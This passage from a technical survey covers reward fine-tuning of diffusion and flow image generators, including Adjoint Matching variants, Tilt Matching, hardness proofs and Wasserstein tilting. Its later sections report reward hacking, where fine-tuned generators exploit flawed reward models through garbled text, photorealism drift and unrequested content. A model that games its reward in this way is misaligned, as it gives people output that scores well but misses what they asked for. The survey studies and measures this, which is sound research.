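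A second experiment, on a smaller ImageNet model, separates the effects of truncation and removing the noise. With the full backward pass, the HPSv2 score was 0.279 with noise and 0.290 without. With the backward pass truncated to the last 10 of 50 steps, it was 0.319 with noise and 0.316 without. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from truncation, which is also possible with memoryless noise.

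Truncation, which leaves the early time steps out of the loss, does not hold the student to the base velocity at those steps, and any resulting change in velocity is hard to control. As Beyler and Bach (2026) point out in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, one network serves all time steps, so training on the late steps also changes the weights used at the early ones.

### Pricing early changes more highly

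Beyler and Bach instead put the restraint into the objective. They keep the memoryless noise and multiply the cost of control by a positive weight $w(t)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda r(X_1) - \int_0^1 \frac{w(t)}{2}\,\|u_t(X_t)\|^2\,dt\Big] .$$

The lean adjoint satisfies the same equation as before, and the target for $u_t$ is only divided by $w(t)$, so training takes no extra compute. A high weight early in the run protects the coarse features that form then, such as which digit an image shows, while a low weight later lets the student raise the reward through finer details. If $w$ falls over time, the objective penalises the KL divergence of the whole of each path and adds a further penalty for the early part.

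Beyler and Bach object to exact tilting because it can move probability between distant modes, so they deliberately chose a method whose solution is not the tilted distribution. On mixtures of Gaussians and handwritten digits, their method kept the modes better balanced for a given reward than Adjoint Matching did. Neither test is strong evidence about large image models, where the modes are harder to count.

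### Getting rid of the backward pass

Adjoint Matching can also be made much faster while still targeting the tilted distribution. Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, observe that its two slow parts, the noisy simulation and the backward pass, both come from using the pretrained sampler as the control problem's reference process. They choose a simpler reference process with a linear drift, which turns noise into a Gaussian with variance $v$.

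A different reference needs a different reward. Multiplying the Gaussian's density by $p_1(x)e^{\lambda r(x)}/\mathcal{N}(x; 0, v)$ gives $p^*$ up to a constant, so the log of this ratio takes the place of $\lambda r$. Its gradient at the endpoint is

$$g_1 = \lambda\nabla r(X_1) + \nabla\log p_1(X_1) + \frac{X_1}{v} .$$

Since the reference drift is linear, carrying this vector back only rescales it:

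$$g_t = \frac{v\,t}{(1-t)^2 + v\,t^2}\;g_1 .$$

For $v = 1$, the reference is the base sampler from the running example, and the factor is the same as in that example. The backward pass does not use a network. The base model contributes the score of its clean images, which Shin and colleagues approximate from the model's velocity at a noisy state.

The method also removes the need to simulate noisy trajectories. At the optimum, the noisy states that lead to a given finished sample $X_1$ have the same distribution as mixtures of $X_1$ with fresh noise $\varepsilon$. The developer can therefore generate $X_1$ with a fast deterministic sampler and use $tX_1 + (1-t)\varepsilon$ as the training state. Before the student reaches the optimum, these pairs of state and sample are distributed differently from those on its noisy trajectories. The optimal student is still a fixed point of the method,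 but Shin and colleagues say that convergence is not guaranteed.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, the efficient version of Adjoint Matching took 4.5 seconds per iteration to generate training samples, compared with 16.7 for the original. Computing the adjoint took 0.4 seconds instead of 34.7, and peak memory for that step fell from 73.6 to 1.6 GB. The efficient version reached a PickScore of 23.16 in 16 GPU-hours, while the original reached 23.00 in 64. Cutting the original from 40 noisy steps to 10 did not help on its own, as it then needed 80 GPU-hours to reach 23.03.

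The other quality metrics were similar for the two methods, and the main comparison includes no measure of diversity. In theory, every choice of $v$ leads to the same optimum, but in practice the choice matters a lot. The best result used $v = 0.02$, while $v = 1$ gave a score of only 21.97, little better than the 21.82 that the pretrained model reaches with ordinary prompt guidance.

### One regression behind many methods

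The variants above differ in their derivations, but they all regress the student onto the base model plus some estimate of a value gradient. *Reward Score Matching* shows that many older fine-tuning methods do the same. Their losses all reduce to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,C(t)\,\big\|\hat s_t(X_t) - \big(\nabla\log p_t(X_t) + \gamma(t)\,\hat g_t\big)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the student's score, $\hat g_t$ is the estimate of $\nabla V_t$, and $\gamma(t)$ and $C(t)$ are weights over time. Some methods add a term that holds the student near its previous version.

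| Method | Estimate of the value gradient | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward's gradient at the predicted clean image, applied directly to the noisy state | A random late step |
| VGG-Flow | The same gradient, passed back through the prediction | All steps, more strongly near the end |
| DRaFT-$K$ | Gradient at the finished image, passed back through the student | The last $K$ steps |
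| Adjoint Matching | Gradient at the finished image, passed back through the base model | All steps |
| Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO | Reward multiplied by the noise added at the step | All steps |

VGG-Flow fits this form only without components that *Reward Score Matching* considers redundant. Policy-gradient methods need no reward gradient. If noise in a certain direction tends to precede high rewards, the average product of reward and noise points in that direction. These methods need many samples to estimate this average. Shin and colleagues report that a prominent group of them generates 12 to 24 images per prompt.

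The table also shows why so many methods weight time steps unevenly. Estimates based on a predicted clean image vary little but are badly biased early in the run. Estimates based on the product of reward and noise avoid that bias but become noisier towards the end, when each step's noise hardly affects the image. Many published weighting schemes give less weight to the steps a method estimates poorly. *Reward Score Matching* instead uses more samples for those steps. With this change, a policy-gradient method reached a GenEval score of 0.97 using about a fifth of the estimated training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier method of the same kind.

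Methods with the same form of loss can have different optima. For the tilted distribution to be a fixed point, the estimate must average to $\nabla V_t$ when the student is optimal. The lean adjoint meets this condition under memoryless noise. Backpropagating the reward's gradient through the student, as DRaFT does, omits the reduction in control cost. At the midpoint of the running example, with $x=0$, the resulting estimate averages 1, while the true gradient is 2, so regression on it would move an optimal student away from the target.

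## Fine-tuning by regression at freely chosen points

Adjoint Matching has to simulate the student because its regression target equals the value gradient on average only when the runs come from an optimal student. A developer who can estimate the value gradient at any noisy state does not need to simulate the student. The developer can instead make noisy states as in pretraining, by mixing an example $x_1$ with noise $x_0$ at a random time $t$. The corrected velocity $b^*_t(x)$ is a fixed function of the state, so a flexible enough student can learn it from any set of training states that covers the regions it will visit. Researchers call training on these mixed states off-policy and training on the student's own runs on-policy.

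### Why a noisy target teaches the wrong velocity

Suppose a developer draws $N$ endpoints from a stochastic flow map at each training state, computes the plug-in estimate of the value gradient, and regresses the student onto it. This target is biased because the plug-in estimate is a ratio of averages. The targets in ordinary flow matching are noisy too, but the noise does no harm because their average is correct.

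In the running example at $t=\tfrac12$ and $x=0$, where the correct velocity is 2, a student trained on one-endpoint targets converges to 4 with the gradient-based formula and to 0 with the gradient-free one, so longer training doesn't remove the error. More endpoints reduce it, but for large $N$ the error of the gradient-based target is about $2.9/N$, so halving it takes twice as many endpoints at every training state.

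### Multiplying through by the denominator

Potaptchik and colleagues remove the bias by never computing the ratio. Let $\hat c_t(x) = \hat b_t(x) - b_t(x)$ be the student's correction to the base velocity. For one endpoint $x_1 = \Phi(\varepsilon; t, x)$, let

$$w = e^{\lambda r(x_1)}, \qquad g = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla r(x_1),$$

so that $g$ is the one-endpoint target and $w$ is the endpoint's weight. The exact correction is $\mathbb{E}[w g]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where both averages run over the noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by the denominator turns this into a condition without a ratio:

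$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\hat c_t(x) - w\,g\,\big] = 0 .$$

A single endpoint gives an unbiased estimate of the left side. We still need a loss whose gradient is this expression. The loss $\|w\,\hat c - w\,g\|^2$ does not work, because its gradient has a second factor of $w$. Its minimiser is $\mathbb{E}[w^2 g]/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, which in the running example is $4/3$ instead of 2.

The Meta Flow Map loss avoids the extra factor with a stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, which tells the training software to treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates:

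$$\Big\|\,\hat c_t(x) + (w-1)\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\hat c_t(x)\big) - w\,g\,\Big\|^2 .$$

The value inside the norm is still $w\hat c - wg$, but the gradient passes only through the first $\hat c$. The derivative with respect to $\hat c$ is therefore $2w(\hat c - g)$, whose average is zero exactly when the condition holds. For every training example, this loss has the same gradient as the weighted regression $w\,\|\hat c - g\|^2$ with $w$ held fixed. The student still regresses onto the one-endpoint target, but examples with high-reward endpoints get more weight. In the running example, the weights shift the average endpoint from 0 to 1, and the average of the gradient-based target, $4-2x_1$, falls from 4 to 2.

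Each training step uses a noised example, one evaluation of the stochastic flow map, one reward evaluation and a backward pass through both evaluations, so the reward must be differentiable. The training states may come from any distribution that covers the whole space. Potaptchik and colleagues use noised data because producing it requires no simulation.

### What exponentiated rewards do to the noise

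Averaged over endpoints, the gradient at a state $x$ is proportional to $e^{V_t(x)}\big(\hat c_t(x) - c^*_t(x)\big)$, where $c^*_t$ is the exact correction. Noised samples from the tilted distribution have density proportional to $p_t(x)\,e^{V_t(x)}$. Training on noised base data with this loss therefore gives each region, on average, the same weight as training on noised samples from the tilted distribution. This helps a network of limited capacity, because it will fit best where its own samples will fall.

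But the emphasis comes from weights, and a few examples can hold most of the weight, as with the particles in Sequential Monte Carlo. In the running example, the effective sample size falls from 26% of the batch at $\lambda=1$ to 4.8% at $\lambda=10$ and 2.0% at $\lambda=50$. With ten copies of the example, it is negligible even at $\lambda=1$. The loss is still unbiased when the effective sample size is that small, but nearly every batch produces a negligible gradient and a rare one produces an enormous gradient. Subtracting a typical reward before exponentiating keeps the overall size of the gradients manageable without moving the fixed point, but it doesn't make them more even.

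How serious this is depends on the product of $\lambda$ and the spread of the reward. HPSv2 has a narrow range. In the Feynman–Kac comparison, the weakest and strongest results differed by only 0.064. A difference of that size changes the weight by a factor of 1.9 at $\lambda=10$ and 25 at $\lambda=50$, and a large batch can tolerate this variation.

### The ImageNet run

Potaptchik and colleagues used these strengths, together with $\lambda=25$, to fine-tune their ImageNet model on HPSv2. They trained on all the ImageNet classes, with a prompt that asked for a high-quality, high-resolution photograph of the class. Every 500 iterations they generated 512 images and scored them with HPSv2 and with two models not used in training, ImageReward and PickScore. All three scores rose steadily at every strength. When the original and fine-tuned models start from the same noise, the fine-tuned model's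 images look cleaner and more colourful but keep the same content.

The run shows that the loss is stable on a real image model. It is weaker evidence that the student reaches the tilted distribution, because the scores don't measure diversity, as in the steering test. The experiment also doesn't compare against other fine-tuning methods, so it doesn't show whether off-policy training reaches the same quality with less compute.

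### Reweighting data without a reward gradient

For a reward that has no gradient, the weights can be applied to the ordinary flow-matching target. Each training pair already contains one correct draw from the endpoint posterior of its noisy state, so this version does not even need a stochastic flow map:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda r(x_1)}\,\big\|\hat b_t(x_t) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Its minimiser is $b^*_t$, the average of $x_1 - x_0$ at each state, weighted by the exponentiated reward. *SIFR* (2026) derives the same formula for a general non-negative weight and points out that weighting the loss has the same effect as making high-reward examples more common in the dataset.

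This weighted flow matching has the same uneven weights as the Meta Flow Map loss. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) fine-tunes models that generate sequences by filling in masked symbols. It calls reweighting to the full tilt in one step "usually an untenable strategy", because the high-variance weights cause mode collapse. It and several related methods instead raise the tilt gradually.

### Tilt Matching

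Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, work out how the velocity changes as the strength rises. Let $a$ be the strength reached so far, and let $b_{t,a}$ be the velocity of the model tilted by $e^{a r}$:

$$b_{t,a}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_1 - X_0)\,e^{a r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{a r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big]} .$$

Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

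$$\frac{\partial b_{t,a}(x)}{\partial a} = \mathrm{Cov}_a\big(X_1 - X_0,\; r(X_1) \mid X_t = x\big),$$

where the covariance uses endpoints from the model at strength $a$. If the endpoints that lie in some direction tend to have higher rewards, the velocity turns in that direction. The formula uses only the reward's values.

At the midpoint of the running example with $x=0$, the covariance is $4/(1+a)^2$. It falls from 4 at $a=0$ to 1 at full strength, $a=1$, as the tilted endpoints gather where the reward is flatter. Integrating it over this range gives the correct velocity of 2. A single step of size 1 would use only the initial slope and give 4, which is the one-endpoint error. Ten steps with exact covariances give 2.16, and a thousand give 2.002.

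Explicit Tilt Matching takes such steps. At each stage it generates samples $x_1$ from the current model, mixes them with fresh noise, and regresses the next velocity onto

$$b_{t,a}(x_t) + h\,r(x_1)\,\big[(x_1 - x_0) - b_{t,a}(x_t)\big],$$

where $h$ is the increase in strength. Implicit Tilt Matching removes the error from finite steps by replacing the target with

$$b_{t,a}(x_t) + \big(e^{h r(x_1)} - 1\big)\big[(x_1 - x_0) - \mathrm{sg}(\hat b_t(x_t))\big].$$

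The student now appears in its own target, behind a stop-gradient as in the Meta Flow Map loss. The fixed point is the exact velocity at strength $a+h$ for any $h$.

#### Why small steps reduce the noise

With small steps, the weights are nearly equal. In the ten-copy example, a first step of $h=0.001$ leaves an effective sample size of 99.98% of the batch.

The implicit loss is also much less noisy than weighted flow matching with equally small steps. Weighted flow matching relearns the whole velocity from the scattered values of $x_1-x_0$, while the implicit loss starts from the known velocity $b_{t,a}$ and learns only the change. At the midpoint of the running example with $h=0.001$, the first stage must raise the velocity by 0.004. A single training example has a standard deviation of about 0.01 under the implicit loss and 1.4 under weighted flow matching. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo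 prove that the implicit loss has the lower gradient variance whenever $h$ is small enough, and show how to train an additional output that minimises the variance for larger steps.

Because Tilt Matching takes small steps, each stage needs samples from the current model. The method never stores or differentiates through a trajectory, and the way the samples are noised can be chosen freely, but it is not off-policy in the way the Meta Flow Map loss is. *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling* (2026) describes each stage as a small fine-tuning problem whose base model is the result of the previous stage. Errors can build up because an imperfect student at one stage generates the training data for the next.

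The number of stages also sets the final strength. After $k$ stages the model has tilted by $kh$, so the developer has to stop when $kh$ reaches $\lambda$. *SIFR* describes how methods that keep reweighting and retraining on their own output collapse as the distribution contracts around the highest-scoring samples. This happens even when each step is correct, because the tilted distribution itself narrows as the strength grows.

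#### Results

The main image experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward and compared the implicit version with Adjoint Matching. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.187 | 0.275 | 0.257 | 0.385 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=1$ | 0.217 | 0.275 | 0.258 | 0.383 |
| Tilt Matching, $\lambda=1$ | 0.447 | 0.279 | 0.266 | 0.338 |
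| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=100$ | 0.787 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.336 |

Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo stress that Tilt Matching gives a sizeable gain without a large reward multiplier. But $\lambda$ is part of the target's definition, and at $\lambda=1$ Tilt Matching and Adjoint Matching have the same target distribution. Their students end with clearly different rewards and diversities, so at least one did not reach that target. It is fairer to compare the methods at equal diversity, where Adjoint Matching with $\lambda=100$ has a much higher ImageReward. The better argument for Tilt Matching is that it works from scores alone, which Adjoint Matching cannot do.

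A second experiment sampled particle configurations from the Lennard-Jones system, a standard test in which particles attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close. The target density is known up to a constant, so samples can be checked against it, but there are no training data. The researchers started with a high-temperature version that is easy to sample and used the difference in energy as the reward. For 13 particles, the student's samples had an effective sample size of 51% relative to the exact target, against 23% for the best earlier method with a reported value. The error in the distribution of energies fell from 1.99 to 0.88. With 55 particles the improvement was small, 26.4 against 28.1.

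These runs used steps of $h=0.001$ with 800 gradient updates each, or 800,000 updates for the full tilt. That is practical for networks with at most 580,000 parameters, but not for a large image generator. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a similar scheme on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and recovered the target with as few as 20 tilts, with running time proportional to the number of tilts. How many tilts a large model needs with a learned reward is still unknown.

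### Compressing the student into a few steps

The losses so far train the student to predict a velocity, so sampling from it still takes many small steps. A flow map for the tilted distribution would need only one or a few. Potaptchik and colleagues propose two ways to train one. The first trains a single network to match the corrected velocity for jumps of zero length, while a consistency loss makes its longer jumps agree with that velocity. The second finishes training the velocity student, then distils it into either an ordinary flow map or a new Meta Flow Map that draws endpoints for the tilted model. The Tilt Matching loss can also be used in the first way. Neither paper tests this reduction in steps. The fine-tuned ImageNet samples took 250 steps, and the Tilt Matching experiments trained only velocities.

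The consistency loss is essential because a long jump has a different velocity from a short one. In the running example, the corrected trajectory through $x=0$ at the midpoint ends at $2/3$. Its velocity is 2 at the midpoint but averages $4/3$ over the remaining half. A one-jump network that learned 2 would land at 1, the mean of the tilted endpoint posterior. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main obstacle to applying standard fine-tuning losses to an existing flow map. Training on high-reward endpoints alone causes a related problem, since those endpoints can conflict with the dynamics of the frozen teacher that supervises the map's other jumps.

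Each stage of this process adds error. The base velocity is slightly wrong. The stochastic flow map draws endpoints from an approximate posterior, so the unbiased loss converges to the correction for that approximation, not for the true posterior. Fitting the student to this correction adds more error, as does distilling the student into the few-step map. The Wasserstein distance from the final map to the target is at most the distance from the map to the multi-step student plus the distance from the student to the target. Better distillation reduces only the first distance, which a developer can measure by comparing the map's samples with the student's. The second can't be measured this way because nobody has samples from the target.

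A few-step student can also learn from fine-tuned teachers at the states the student itself visits. *FlowMap-OPD* (2026) starts from three specialist teachers, fine-tuned on separate rewards for rendering text, following prompts with several objects, and human preference. The student generates with its own long jumps, and training compares its velocity with a teacher's at the states where those jumps land. After 300 updates, one student matched or exceeded all three specialists on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a text-rendering score of 0.883 against the specialist's 0.850. *MeanFlowAdvantage* (2026) also transfers improvements from a reward-guided multi-step teacher, through a loss on the average velocity that the student uses to generate samples. Mammadov and colleagues fine-tune a flow map directly, without a velocity student, for a target other than the tilted distribution.

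### When the training states miss the target

Off-policy training depends on the base model's samples overlapping with the target. If the best-scoring point of the running example moves from 2 to 10, with $\lambda=1$, the tilted distribution becomes $\mathcal{N}(\tfrac{20}{3}, \tfrac13)$. About 88% of it lies above 6, where the base model puts one sample in a billion, so a training set of a million examples will almost certainly contain none there. This matters less for the states early in the run, since both models begin with the same noise. But late in the run, the student has to move through regions where it had no training examples, and its velocity there is an extrapolation.

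Aminian and colleagues measure this kind of coverage for language models with the chi-squared divergence, the variance of $p^*(x)/p_1(x)$ over samples from the base model. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, is $1/(1 + \text{divergence})$. In the original running example the divergence is 2.9. The unbiased loss is subject to the same limit, because "unbiased" describes an average over infinitely many draws, including the one in a billion that carries the weight.

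A partial remedy is to take some training states from the student's own runs. Potaptchik and colleagues note that their loss allows this because its fixed point is the same for any choice of states. The student then trains on states it reaches when sampling, but the endpoints still come from the base model's posterior. Near the start of a run, that posterior is close to $p_1$, so high-reward endpoints are as rare as before.

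Tilt Matching draws both the states and the endpoints from a model that has already moved most of the way to the next target, so they overlap well with it. Other recent methods also use the current model's samples. *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) trains a flow model to choose actions. It computes regression targets from a critic, a network that predicts how much reward an action will bring. Its loss is an average over samples from the unknown target, so the method substitutes samples from the current model and repeats the process. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) adds noise to a few-step student's own outputs and differentiates the reward through a single prediction from each. Drawing fresh samples takes little computation because the student needs only a few function evaluations for each one.

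Drawing fresh samples does not improve the base model, which learned from the same data and may be unreliable in the regions the reward favours. An on-policy student can reach those regions, but its targets come from the base velocity and the stochastic flow map, which are also extrapolating there.

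## Limits that come from the target itself

The errors described so far come from estimating the value gradient or from fitting a student to it. The tilted distribution itself also causes problems. For some rewards, very likely no efficient algorithm can reach it. When an algorithm does reach it, the tilt magnifies any mistake in the reward.

### Rewards that allow efficient sampling

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies when an algorithm can sample from $p_1(x)\,e^{r(x)}$ in time polynomial in the number of dimensions $d$, where $r$ includes the strength $\lambda$. The algorithm may query the base model's exact score at every noise level, and the distribution of its samples may differ from the target by a small Wasserstein distance.

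Linear rewards, $r(x) = v\cdot x$, are always tractable. The endpoint posterior weights each clean sample $x_1$ by $p_1(x_1)\,e^{-\|x - t x_1\|^2/(2(1-t)^2)}$. Multiplying by $e^{v\cdot x_1}$ and completing the square gives the base model's endpoint posterior at a shifted state:

$$p_{1|t}(x_1 \mid x)\,e^{v\cdot x_1} \;\propto\; p_{1|t}\Big(x_1 \;\Big|\; x + \frac{(1-t)^2}{t}\,v\Big).$$

The tilted expected endpoint at $x$ is therefore the base model's expected endpoint at the shifted state. One network evaluation per step gives the exact corrected velocity without sampling endpoints.

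Some convex quadratic rewards reduce to this case. If $r(x) = \tfrac12\|Lx\|^2$ and the matrix $L$ has $k$ rows, an identity called the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform gives

$$e^{\frac12\|Lx\|^2} = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_k)}\big[e^{z\cdot Lx}\big].$$

The tilted distribution is then a mixture of linear tilts, one for each $z$. The algorithm lays a grid over the possible $z$, estimates the weight of each linear tilt, picks one at random using those weights, and samples from it. The running time is polynomial in $d$ but exponential in $k$.

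*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends this to any smooth enough convex reward that depends on only $k$ linear features of the sample. The algorithm bounds the reward from above with a function built from its tangent planes, samples from the resulting mixture of linear tilts, and rejects some samples to correct for the difference. It needs up to $(1+4SR)^k$ planes, where $S$ is the reward's steepest slope and $R$ is the largest possible size of the feature vector. With $SR = 10$, that is 41 planes for one feature, about 69,000 for three and about $10^{16}$ for ten.

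Convex quadratics that depend on many directions are NP-hard. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

### Why a single measurement can be hard

Concave quadratic rewards are even harder. They arise in inverse problems, where one noisy linear measurement $y = w\cdot x + n$ gives the reward $-(y - w\cdot x)^2/(2\nu^2)$. Moitra and colleagues prove that exact tilting is NP-hard with just one such measurement.

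Their proof uses PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers $w = (w_1,\dots,w_d)$ splits into two groups with equal sums. A vector $x$ of plus and minus ones assigns each number to a group, and the sums are equal exactly when $w\cdot x = 0$. Let the base distribution be uniform over all $2^d$ such vectors. Its score has a simple formula, because each coordinate of a noisy state is an independent mixture of two Gaussians. Then choose the reward

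$$r(x) = -(d+5)\,(w\cdot x)^2 .$$

An equal split has reward 0 and weight 1. For any other vector, $w\cdot x$ is a non-zero whole number, so the weight is at most $e^{-(d+5)}$. There are at most $2^d$ of these vectors, so their total weight is below 0.005. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution therefore puts at least 99.5% of its probability on equal splits. Anyone with an efficient sampler could draw one sample, round its coordinates to plus or minus one, and check whether the sums agree. This would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

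The running example also has a concave quadratic reward, but it is easy because a Gaussian times the exponential of a concave quadratic is another Gaussian. In the hard case, the base distribution has exponentially many separate modes and the reward depends on all the coordinates at once.

### What the hardness results cover

These worst-case theorems show that no efficient method works for every base model and every reward of a given form, but they do not show that typical image rewards are hard. Extra structure can help. For linear measurements, Moitra and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm from 2025 that requires the base distribution to be locally log-concave.

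The single-measurement proof also uses exponentially large coefficients, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the coefficients, like the one for convex quadratics. The researchers think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. The MAX-CUT result does not leave this possibility open.

The positive results assume bounded samples and exact scores. A real network's errors are small on average over the base model's noisy states, but a tilted sampler visits other states. Even the linear method evaluates the network at shifted points, which can lie far outside the training data when $v$ is large.

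Both papers study inference-time algorithms, and the second leaves fine-tuning as an open question, but the PARTITION argument also applies to fine-tuning if we count training time. A developer could build the base model and reward from a given list of numbers, train a student, and draw one sample to get the answer. So no fine-tuning method can reach the tilted distribution in polynomial time for every base model and reward, unless the same unlikely collapse occurs. The theorem does not rule out a student that takes exponentially long to train and then samples quickly.

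This is consistent with the convergence results for Sequential Monte Carlo and Adjoint Matching, because those results allow any number of particles or training steps. If only one equal split exists, two of the $2^d$ base samples have reward 0, and a population or training run of realistic size will almost never include either of them.

### Exact tilting magnifies reward errors

Suppose the learned reward is $\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$, where $r$ is what the developer wants and $e$ is the model's error. Then

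$$p_1(x)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(x)} = p_1(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}\,e^{\lambda e(x)} .$$

Even a perfect sampler multiplies each sample's relative probability by $e^{\lambda e(x)}$, where $e(x)$ is the reward model's error. Suppose all images have the same true reward, but one in a thousand from the base model has an artefact. If the reward model overrates those images by 1 and scores all others correctly, their share rises from 0.1% to 0.27% at $\lambda=1$, 13% at $\lambda=5$ and 96% at $\lambda=10$.

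The running example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. The true reward is still $-(x-2)^2$, but the learned reward is $-(x-3)^2$, which peaks at $x=3$ instead of $x=2$. The table gives mean rewards under exact tilting by the learned reward.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Mean of samples | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | −2.75 | −0.75 |
| 1.3 | 2.17 | −0.97 | −0.31 |
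| 3 | 2.57 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 2.86 | −0.07 | −0.78 |

The learned reward keeps improving, but the true reward peaks at $\lambda = 1.3$. This is reward over-optimisation without any estimation error. Over-concentration from using too few endpoints would add to it.

### Over-optimisation in image models

The same pattern has appeared in experiments with image generators. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the training reward and PickScore, which was not used in training, rose together early in fine-tuning, but PickScore later stalled or fell. By then the model had begun to add people the prompts did not mention and to drift towards an anime style.

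Reward models often fail to penalise artefacts. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. The preference model HPS did so in 53%, close to chance, and an aesthetic predictor in only 42%. Fine-tuning the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS raised aesthetic scores but made the images match their prompts less well. Janus-Pro generates images token by token instead of by diffusion, but the test on image pairs evaluates the reward models themselves.

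A larger preference dataset does not solve the problem by itself. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes from Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of anonymous models. They used it to fine-tune two strong generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, and had a separate vision-language model compare the fine-tuned models with the base models.

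| Reward used in training | FLUX.2-dev: win rate against base | Ideogram-4: win rate against base |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| Preference and checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| The same, plus a penalty for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 55.3% |

The penalty applied only to prompts that called for strict adherence. The results come from the best of five checkpoints for each run, so optimising the preference reward alone made Ideogram-4 clearly worse even at its best checkpoint. All the Ideogram-4 runs also included a reward for rendering text correctly.

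In blind human votes on Arena, the final FLUX.2-dev model gained 69 Elo points over its base, or a win in about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, with an uncertainty of 13. People did not rate the preference-only models, so the votes show that the combined reward works but do not measure the damage from preference alone. Each configuration had only one training run.

The researchers examined 205 failures of the improved FLUX.2-dev model and found two recurring exploits, garbled text and a drift towards photorealism. They wrote questions to detect these exploits, and an existing vision-language model answered them about the generated images during training. Rewarding images that passed the detectors gave a win rate of 52.6%. Cancelling any positive preference reward for images that failed them gave 63.5%, perhaps because this added no new score for the model to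 exploit.

None of these fine-tuned models samples its tilted distribution exactly, so the declines may partly reflect training errors. But the two numerical examples show that better sampling would not remove the effect of a wrong reward.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The tilted distribution is the optimum only because the objective measures closeness by KL divergence. Using the squared Wasserstein distance as the penalty instead gives

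$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \frac1\lambda\,W_2^2(q, p_1) .$$

Every sample from $q$ now corresponds to a base sample $y$ that has moved, and the cost depends only on the distance. The best destination can therefore be chosen separately for each $y$:

$$T(y) = \arg\max_x\Big\{r(x) - \frac1\lambda\|x-y\|^2\Big\} .$$

In the running example, $T(y) = 1 + y/2$, so the optimum is $\mathcal{N}(1,\tfrac14)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(\tfrac43,\tfrac13)$. KL tilting changes how likely each sample is, while the Wasserstein penalty moves the samples themselves.

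Moitra and colleagues compare KL tilting with the Wasserstein optimum on a base distribution with two equal modes, at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and a reward that peaks at 2. KL tilting puts about 89% of samples in the right-hand mode. The Wasserstein optimum leaves half the samples around 2 and moves the other half from −2 to around 0, where the base density is about a thirtieth of its peak. In an image model, the samples around 0 could correspond to blends of two kinds of picture, which the base model rarely generates.

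The penalty also changes which rewards are easy.

| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | efficient | efficient |
| Concave quadratic in one direction | NP-hard | efficient |
| Convex in a few directions | efficient | efficient |
| Convex quadratic in many directions | NP-hard | NP-hard |

With a concave reward, finding $T(y)$ is a standard convex optimisation problem. In the PARTITION case, the Wasserstein method moves each vector towards the plane $w\cdot x=0$, where its entries are generally no longer plus or minus one. The method is fast because it does not have to find an equal split. The NP-hardness result in the last row uses a fixed limit on the Wasserstein distance instead of a penalty. Neural reward models are generally neither convex nor concave, so no guarantee in the table applies to them under either penalty.

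### Wasserstein-tilted flow maps

Using $W_2$ directly would require generating a base sample and then moving it in a separate step. Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, which Mammadov and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead build the movement into the generator. They penalize the squared correction to the base velocity, as in the noiseless control problem described earlier. In the running example, the penalty for moving an endpoint by a distance $\delta$ is $\delta^2/\pi$.

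In training, a frozen copy of the student flow map jumps from noise to a state $x_t$, then to $x_\tau$ at a random later time $\tau$, and finally to the endpoint $x_1$. With $u_\tau$ for the student's current correction to the base velocity, the estimated value is

$$\hat V = \lambda r(x_1) - \frac{1-t}{2}\,\|u_\tau(x_\tau)\|^2 .$$

The student regresses its correction at $x_t$ onto the gradient of this estimate, and a consistency loss keeps its long jumps in agreement with the new velocity. The estimate is random only in the choice of $\tau$. Because the estimate contains no average of exponentiated rewards, it avoids the bias of the plug-in estimate. The paper proves that an exact update of this kind improves the objective until it reaches the optimum.

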